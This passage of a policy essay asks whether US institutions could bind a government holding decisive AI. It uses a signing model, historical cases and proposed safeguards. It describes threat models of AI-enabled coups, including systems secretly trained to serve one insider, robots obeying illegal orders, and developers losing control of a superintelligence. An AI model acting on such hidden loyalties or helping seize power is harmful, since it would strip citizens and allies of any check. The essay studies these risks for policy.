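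Nearly nine months after the first announcement, Anthropic had defeated one designation and was still fighting the other. It had a contract, constitutional rights, expensive lawyers and a public record of officials explaining their motives. An allied ministry that lost access to an American model on national security grounds would have none of these, and it would face judges who defer to the executive.

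## Whether American institutions could bind a government with decisive AI

A government with decisive AI would have systems so far ahead that it could impose its will on all other states. In June 2026 the US government could cut foreigners off from the best AI models, but it did not have this wider power. Nobody has built decisive AI, and experts disagree about whether and when machines will surpass people in most fields. Decisive AI is the hardest case for the theory of democratic self-restraint because a government that had it could break any promise without fearing other states.

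Sceptics argue that legislatures, courts and elections restrain a president because he needs officials, soldiers, companies and taxpayers to carry out his decisions, and that decisive AI could do much of their work. He might acquire it in secret and too quickly for anyone to react. Foreign governments could then no longer punish him for breaking his word, so their safety would depend on the character of whoever controlled the system.

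### Why presidents need other people

In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor who was demanding tapes of White House conversations. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and a third official carried out the order. The refusals alarmed the public and strengthened the push to impeach Nixon. He soon had to accept another prosecutor, who won a Supreme Court ruling for the tapes. Nixon resigned the following August.

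Soldiers often refuse to help with coups. In August 1991, for example, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, cites this episode as an example of how people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders acts as a check in every political system.

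A government's need for money can restrain it in a similar way. If the English kings after 1688 had not needed soldiers or Parliament's taxes, they would have had much less reason to keep their promises to lenders.

### Doing without them

Forethought describes three ways in which AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 could remove this check. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could train systems to serve him secretly while they appeared to serve the institution that bought them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

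In one of the report's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The builders train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys them.

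The report estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an expert-level system, if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Nobody has shown that this efficiency is achievable, and robots that could replace soldiers need much more engineering. The American armed forces have about 1.3 million active-duty members, but a president would not have to replace them all. Successful coups have sometimes needed only a few battalions, as long as other forces did not intervene.

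AI could also increase a president's power without any illegal act. Governments leave many of their legal powers unused because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. Congress would still have to approve spending, but if the state drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies, it would depend less on ordinary taxpayers, as oil-funded governments already do. Forethought expects such a government to become less accountable.

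### Speed, secrecy and punishment

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that decisive AI would arrive too fast for democratic control. They examine the proposal that the United States should race China to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept its supporters' assumptions, chiefly that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that these assumptions imply the race is self-defeating. The race could provoke a war, because rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. The developers could lose control of the system. Even a system under perfect control could end liberal democracy in the country that built it.

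This last danger arises because whoever controlled the system would have the same military advantage over other Americans as the United States had over other states. The controller could be one company, one project leader or part of the security establishment. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing makes this danger worse because the developers would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Americans would then face the same commitment problem as a foreign partner, since their government could promise to respect their rights but nobody could enforce the promise.

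Secrecy would probably be incomplete. The same paper argues that a rival would find it hard to miss a superintelligence project, given the data centres, electricity and researchers it would need. But a satellite picture of a data centre does not show what the model inside can do, what its builders trained it to obey or who may give it orders. Partners would know that the United States was building something powerful but would have little idea whether its institutions still controlled it.

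Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the system could also defeat nuclear deterrence. Britain and France would then lose their last means of punishing an attack. Economic penalties would also lose force. A later Forethought essay describes a scenario in which superintelligence leaves the United States with 99 per cent of world output. A European boycott would then barely affect the country.

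### The signing model again

In the original example, a partner gained 10 from a kept deal, lost 30 from a broken one and got 2 from hedging, so it could tolerate a 0.2 chance of betrayal. A state that gives up its alternatives and is then betrayed by a government with decisive AI may never recover its independence. If its loss, L, rises from 30 to 90, the highest chance of betrayal it can accept is

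(10 − 2) / (10 + 90) = 0.08.

The partner must now be 92 per cent sure that the promise will last as long as the deal does. If the risk is spread evenly over five presidential terms, it can be at most about 1.7 per cent per term, compared with 4.4 per cent before.

Institutions have to perform much better to meet this standard. If there is an even chance that a president would want to break the promise, Congress could satisfy the original partner by stopping him 60 per cent of the time. Now it has to stop him at least 84 per cent of the time. Even if Congress votes to stop him nine times in ten and he obeys nine in ten of those votes, he is stopped only 81 per cent of the time. The chance of betrayal is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.81), or 0.095, which is still too high.

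The other quantities would also change. If American AI made its partners much richer, V might rise from 10 to 40, and the tolerable risk would be 38/130, or about 0.29. Hedging might also become far worse, because a country without frontier AI could fall too far behind to catch up. With V at 10, L at 90 and H at −10, the tolerable risk would return to 0.2. Many states might therefore accept American leadership in AI without trusting the United States any more than before.

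### A gradual or short lead

The sceptical argument depends on one state gaining a sudden and lasting lead. Katzke and Futerman think AI would give its first developer a decisive advantage only if military capability jumped very rapidly. If it improved gradually, other states could develop their own systems and roughly keep up, and a rival that saw itself losing could steal the research or attack the project before it was finished.

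The American monopoly on atomic weapons lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in August 1949. If a lead in AI is also short, a president has to expect that other states will be able to retaliate later, and a partner's loss is less likely to be permanent. Courts and legislatures would also have time to act, which they would not have if the change took months. The courts took more than a year to deal with even the emergency tariffs.

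This reply applies better to China than to small states such as Denmark. A gradual lead that leaves the great powers roughly equal may still leave small states without any comparable system, and the United States could then coerce them but not China. A leading state can also do harm without decisive AI. In 2026 the US government withdrew foreigners' access to models when other American companies, and to some extent Chinese ones, had systems not far behind.

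### Laboratories that can refuse

Several competing private companies build the strongest American models. A president who wanted to use AI against a partner would need the cooperation of a company, or at least of its staff. Anthropic kept its limits on military use when the Pentagon blacklisted it and throughout two lawsuits. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

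These refusals show that laboratories can say no, but that one refusal achieves little. Other companies took over the drone work. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, which somewhat harmed the Pentagon too, and the courts partly backed the punishment. A refusal stops a government only when every capable company refuses, or when the company that refuses is far ahead of the others.

A single person can expose a secret plan to betray a partner. Suppose each member of a project has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. If 1,000 people know of the plan, exposure is practically certain. With 100, the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 10 it is less than 10 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since real employees influence one another and fear prosecution, but they show why the size of the workforce matters. Automating AI research is the most likely route to the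 sudden leap on which decisive AI depends, and it also reduces the number of people a company needs, so this check would be weakest when partners most needed it.

The laboratories could also become the source of the danger, since Forethought thinks their executives are best placed to build secret loyalties into AI systems. It wants several companies to supply the military, so that no single company could subvert all the military's systems. It also opposes merging AI development into a single government project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Foreign partners have a further reason to oppose such a merger. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht warns that governments running such projects might be reluctant to share, and notes that some American policy writers already question sharing even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada,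 Australia and New Zealand.

### Courts, elections and obedience

American institutions were still working at the end of 2026. Trump's government stopped collecting the emergency tariffs after losing in the Supreme Court. In November his party lost both houses of Congress, and IBTimes UK's *Democrats Regained the Lead in Congress* reports that he indicated he would accept the results. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, describes the new Congress as giving foreign governments and businesses a stronger counterweight to a president whose decisions shape access to American technology.

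Congress could check the government mainly by investigating it, withholding money and rejecting nominees. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026) points out that most major legislation will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and that the Democrats could be as many as 11 senators and 31 representatives short of overriding a veto. They could investigate a decision to cut off an ally but would need many Republicans to reverse it by law.

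One reason for optimism is that American institutions have survived world wars, civil war and presidents who resented them. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and he returned them on the day the Supreme Court ruled against him. If American presidents obey the courts in wartime, they might also obey them when they have decisive AI.

But the Supreme Court commands no troops, and the marshals who enforce its orders belong to the Justice Department. A president who defied it would face officials, officers, companies and legislators who thought they should obey the judges rather than him. Presidents know this and seldom defy the Court. The courts' authority depends on the same cooperation that decisive AI could make unnecessary. A president might still obey out of conviction or habit, but foreign partners would no longer have reason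 to expect the same of a successor who had neither.

### Would the leader still want institutions?

Ikenberry's *After Victory* counters that a wide power gap gives a leading state more reason to build institutions that will outlast its lead. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, it offered to place atomic energy under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their weapons until the controls were working.

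Ikenberry's argument concerns a leading state that is strong but will eventually decline, and he had no need to consider one that would never be overtaken. Decisive AI removes the expectation of decline. A state that believes its lead is permanent has no reason to prepare for future weakness, and one that can impose its will does not need to win others' consent.

His logic applies before the lead becomes decisive. At that stage a government needs chips, talent and bases from its partners and has to fear that rivals will attack its data centres, so it has good reason to offer restraint in return for its partners' help. But the offer has to bind the government once the lead is decisive, when those reasons have gone.

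A country made immensely rich by AI would gain little by plundering its partners, so even weak scruples might be enough to stop it. The later Forethought essay argues similarly that seizing control of other nations is not an important American goal and that the United States would lose little by giving up the option. That is plausible for most presidents. But some might want territory, military advantage or obedience for its own sake, and if they could break a promise without consequences, even a small benefit would be reason enough to do it.

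If the lead is decisive, the reply about gradual progress fails by definition. Laboratories can resist only while their systems still depend on many people, and judges and voters can restrain a president only as long as he lets them. The remaining restraints are the low value of exploitation to a rich country and any limits its government has locked in beforehand.

### Devices that could be built in advance

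A promise made before decisive AI exists could rely on several devices, and a partner should compare how easily the United States could undo each one.

| Device | Who can reverse it | How fast | Would partners notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute requiring Congress's consent to cut partners off | Congress with the president's signature, or a president who ignores it | Months by repeal; at once by disobedience | Yes, unless the government quietly slows or weakens the service |
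| A right for partners to sue | Congress, for future cases; judges, by reading it narrowly | Months or years, though a cut-off can take effect before any ruling | Yes, but the evidence may be secret |
| Allied evaluators inside laboratories | The company, or the White House by asking it to | A day | Yes, because their own staff lose access |
| Computers and model copies held abroad | The United States can stop new versions, but needs sabotage or force to remove existing ones | Updates stop at once; a copy works until it is obsolete | Yes |
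| AI systems built to refuse unlawful orders | Whoever can retrain or replace them | Possibly days or weeks | Only if outsiders can test the systems in use |

The statute would resemble Section 1250A, which requires Congress's consent to leave NATO. It would be most useful if it forbade companies to cut off an allied government on the executive's order alone, because the companies' lawyers could then cite a legal duty in response to a letter like the one of June 2026.

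For allied governments to sue, Congress would need to give them standing and waive American immunity. Since courts are slow, Congress could also make every cut-off lapse after, say, thirty days unless a court had approved it, so that delay would hurt the American government instead of the partner. Money would be a poor remedy. An award of 60 against a loss of 90 would restore the tolerable risk to 0.2, but no court could put a price on lost independence or collect an award from a government that no longer obeyed judges.

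Evaluators are easier to remove, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September 2026. They are mainly useful as a warning. If allied staff work in every leading laboratory and suddenly lose access, their governments know that something has changed. The staff would still miss a model developed at a site they had never been told about.

Copies held abroad are different because a model running on computers that a partner owns and can operate alone would keep working until somebody destroyed it. The June letter, by contrast, worked by making a company switch something off. Keeping a copy abroad is not enough, since an American company that held the keys could disable a data centre in Frankfurt from California. Washington also has a serious reason to refuse partners such copies, because each one is another that a rival could steal. A copy also loses value as newer models appear, so if AI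 is advancing quickly, which is when a partner would need a copy most, it might protect the partner for only a few months.

Forethought suggests agreements "akin to the Manhattan Project's Quebec Agreement" as one way for countries to share decisions over AI. That agreement failed Britain partly because it was secret. A partner that wanted a veto over the use of decisive AI would need an agreement that was public, approved by Congress and, if possible, built into the AI system, so that certain actions required a key held by the partner.

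### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI systems replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, designers could try to make those systems refuse instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the main proposal for doing so. It concerns AI agents that can do computer-based work as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which analyzes the proposal, explains that such agents should refuse illegal actions even when these would serve the people they work for. The proposal borrows from ordinary agency law, under which an employee who breaks the law for his employer remains accountable.

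O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want officials to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power. On a Lawfare podcast, Cullen O'Keefe called the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* gives reasons for choosing law over morality as the standard. Law comes from a small set of recognised sources, tends to be more precise than morality and has procedures for settling disagreements. An agent that refuses to break the law also spares the would-be victim from having to sue afterwards.

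This would benefit Americans, and also partners wherever breaking a promise also breaks American law. An agent told to collect an unlawful tariff, for example, would decline on the first day instead of collecting it for a year. Some difficulties remain even in these cases. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on human ideas such as intent, and that acts that are harmless when a person does them can do damage when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale.

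A more basic problem for a foreign partner is that betraying it is often legal. Congress may override a treaty, presidents may leave most agreements after giving notice, and many promises of protection are too vague for any order to violate. An agent that followed American law perfectly would carry out all these decisions. Where the law is disputed, the agent's actions would depend on whose interpretation it accepted. An agent that relied on the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would have helped the government leave the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without the notice that Congress had required.

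Rules written to protect a country's own citizens can even shift the danger abroad. Forethought considers, as one of its more speculative ideas, forbidding fully autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, so that the country could use them only abroad or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home. That rule would do a lot to prevent a coup, but it would not protect other countries, such as Canada. To help partners, the designers would have to make the system obey international law or the government's promise to them, and the later Forethought essay recommends that allies press for this.

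According to the essay, a truly binding version would require a superintelligence that refused to crush other countries even if Americans retrained it, switched it off, passed new laws or built a stronger model to replace it. That would mean permanently handing military and political power to a machine, which most Americans might well think insane. Partners would also struggle to verify that this had been done. Deeks's work on classified AI points towards testing as a remedy. Tests could show how the system responds to an order to attack an ally, but not whether people and other AI systems could overpower it. Forethought compares judging the latter to predicting who would win a civil war.

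A version that people can undo binds much less, but it still has some value. If retraining every military system took weeks and several teams, a president could not break a promise on impulse, and engineers would have time to object or tell someone.

### Leverage in place of trust

Partners can also reduce their need to trust American institutions by keeping the ability to hurt the United States if it breaks its word. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommend finding leverage at chokepoints in the AI supply chain, where few countries can supply something essential. They sort possible futures by the speed of progress and by the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. Leverage helps in almost all of these futures and is most valuable when progress is fast and the gap is large, when they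 expect Washington to have both the motive and the means to restrict access.

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. Japan and South Korea supply materials and memory. The later Forethought essay adds that partners could host data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, and invest in those companies. It also proposes that they be able to threaten to sell chip-making equipment to China instead, though it says this is far outside what allied governments would now consider. Carrying out the threat would mean turning to a state with fewer domestic checks to back its own promises of restraint.

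The advantage of leverage over the devices in the table is that the partner holds it, so no American president, court or majority in Congress can waive it. Leverage can also reduce L. If a partner could stop its deliveries early enough to limit its loss to 30, it would again tolerate a 0.2 risk of betrayal, whatever it thought of Congress. But stopping deliveries affects only future chips. The United States would keep the chips it already had, and if those were enough to run a decisive model, it would not need further deliveries.

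Using leverage also encourages the other side to find alternatives. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* calls leverage a depreciating asset that a country may be able to use only once before its customers find other suppliers. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) cites Japan, which restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, after which South Korea developed its own industry. Chatham House still advises countries with industrial strengths to specialise until they are indispensable in one segment. That advice is sound if the product takes a decade to copy but risky if it takes two years.

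Another option is for allies to build frontier models of their own. In an interview described by Reed, Leicht estimated that this would cost a group of democracies about $500 billion over four years. The Forethought essay advises against trying, because catching up would be very hard. Even a second-best model would make hedging more valuable, though, and a partner with a tolerable alternative can refuse a bad deal. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* rejects self-sufficiency but argues that partners should keep enough capacity and choice to prevent dependence from becoming subordination.

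Partners could also use their leverage to prevent decisive AI altogether. Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China would both prefer that neither build superintelligence, and that each would race only if it believed the other was racing. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 10, a mutual race at 1, racing alone at 2 and being left behind at 0. Each should then hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspection might give it that much confidence, since the largest data centres are hard to hide. They concede that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or needed much less computing power, and their conclusion depends on both governments accepting how dangerous the race is. Such an agreement is attractive to a weaker partner because it depends on inspecting data centres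 rather than on a future president's intentions, which nobody can inspect.

The most extreme proposal in the Forethought essay is a last resort for when such efforts have failed. Allies would demand a means of destroying American data centres and use it if Washington cut them off. In Schelling's terms, the United States would make its promise credible by giving others the power to hurt it. The threat would be believable only if an allied government were willing to attack the country that protects it, and a false alarm could start a war. Washington would have no reason to accept this arrangement once its lead was secure, so allies would have to ask for it, like everything else in the table, while the United States still needed their chips.
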